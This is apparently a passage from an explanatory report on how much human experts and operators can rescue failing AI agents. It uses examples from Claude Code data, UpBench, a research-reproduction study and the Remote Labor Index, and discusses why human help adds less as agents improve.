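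But Anthropic did not assign people to tasks at random, and the ratings may exaggerate the effect of expertise. Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user, so a user could look more expert partly because the session went well. Experts may also be more likely to run tests or save their work, which would provide firm evidence of success more often even if their results were no better.

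Experts might succeed because they spot errors, give better instructions at the start, or know facts that the agent lacks. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt from an expert and about five per prompt from a novice, which suggests that the difference begins well before anything goes wrong. To measure repair skill alone, researchers would have to give novices and experts the same failed runs and the same facts, then replay the agent with each person's correction.

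### What happens as agents improve?

A better agent leaves fewer failures for people to repair, so human help can raise the success rate by less. Suppose an airline's agent fails 40 of 100 bookings and an operator repairs half of those failures, which raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. If a new agent fails only 5 bookings, repairing half of them adds 2.5 points. If the remaining failures are also harder and the operator repairs only one in five, the gain is 1 point.

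Each rescue also takes more watching. If the operator watches each booking for two minutes, that is 10 minutes per rescue with the first agent and 80 with the new one, or 200 if the new agent's failures are harder.

Bian Que fits this pattern. After five automated attempts, people could add at most 5.8 points, however good their corrections were. The six remaining events involved unclear causes or knowledge that the agent didn't have, and the engineers couldn't solve one of them either. In the study of published research, the agent fully dealt with missing or broken files on four papers where people working without it had failed to. A person may well be unable to fix the problems that stop an agent this capable.

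The remaining failures aren't always harder for people to repair, though. In UpBench, Claude Sonnet 4 had the fewest failures and the highest rescue rate. Its failures may have been easier to fix, or it may have made better use of the feedback. Failures that happen because the agent wasn't told a preference also stay easy to repair, however good the agent becomes.

People can still have work to do in practice when agents score highly on a benchmark. On Nadgir and colleagues' updated version of the standard test of reproducing research, the best agent solved every task and the next four solved 97.4%. Yet six of their 25 sessions with real papers involved human help, ranging from a minor suggestion to a complete change of direction.

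Companies also give better agents harder work. In the Claude Code data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects such as architecture and video production, rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. More than four in five projects still fell below the standard of a paid professional. Some of those may need only a short correction and others may need a person to start again, but the success rate doesn't distinguish between them.
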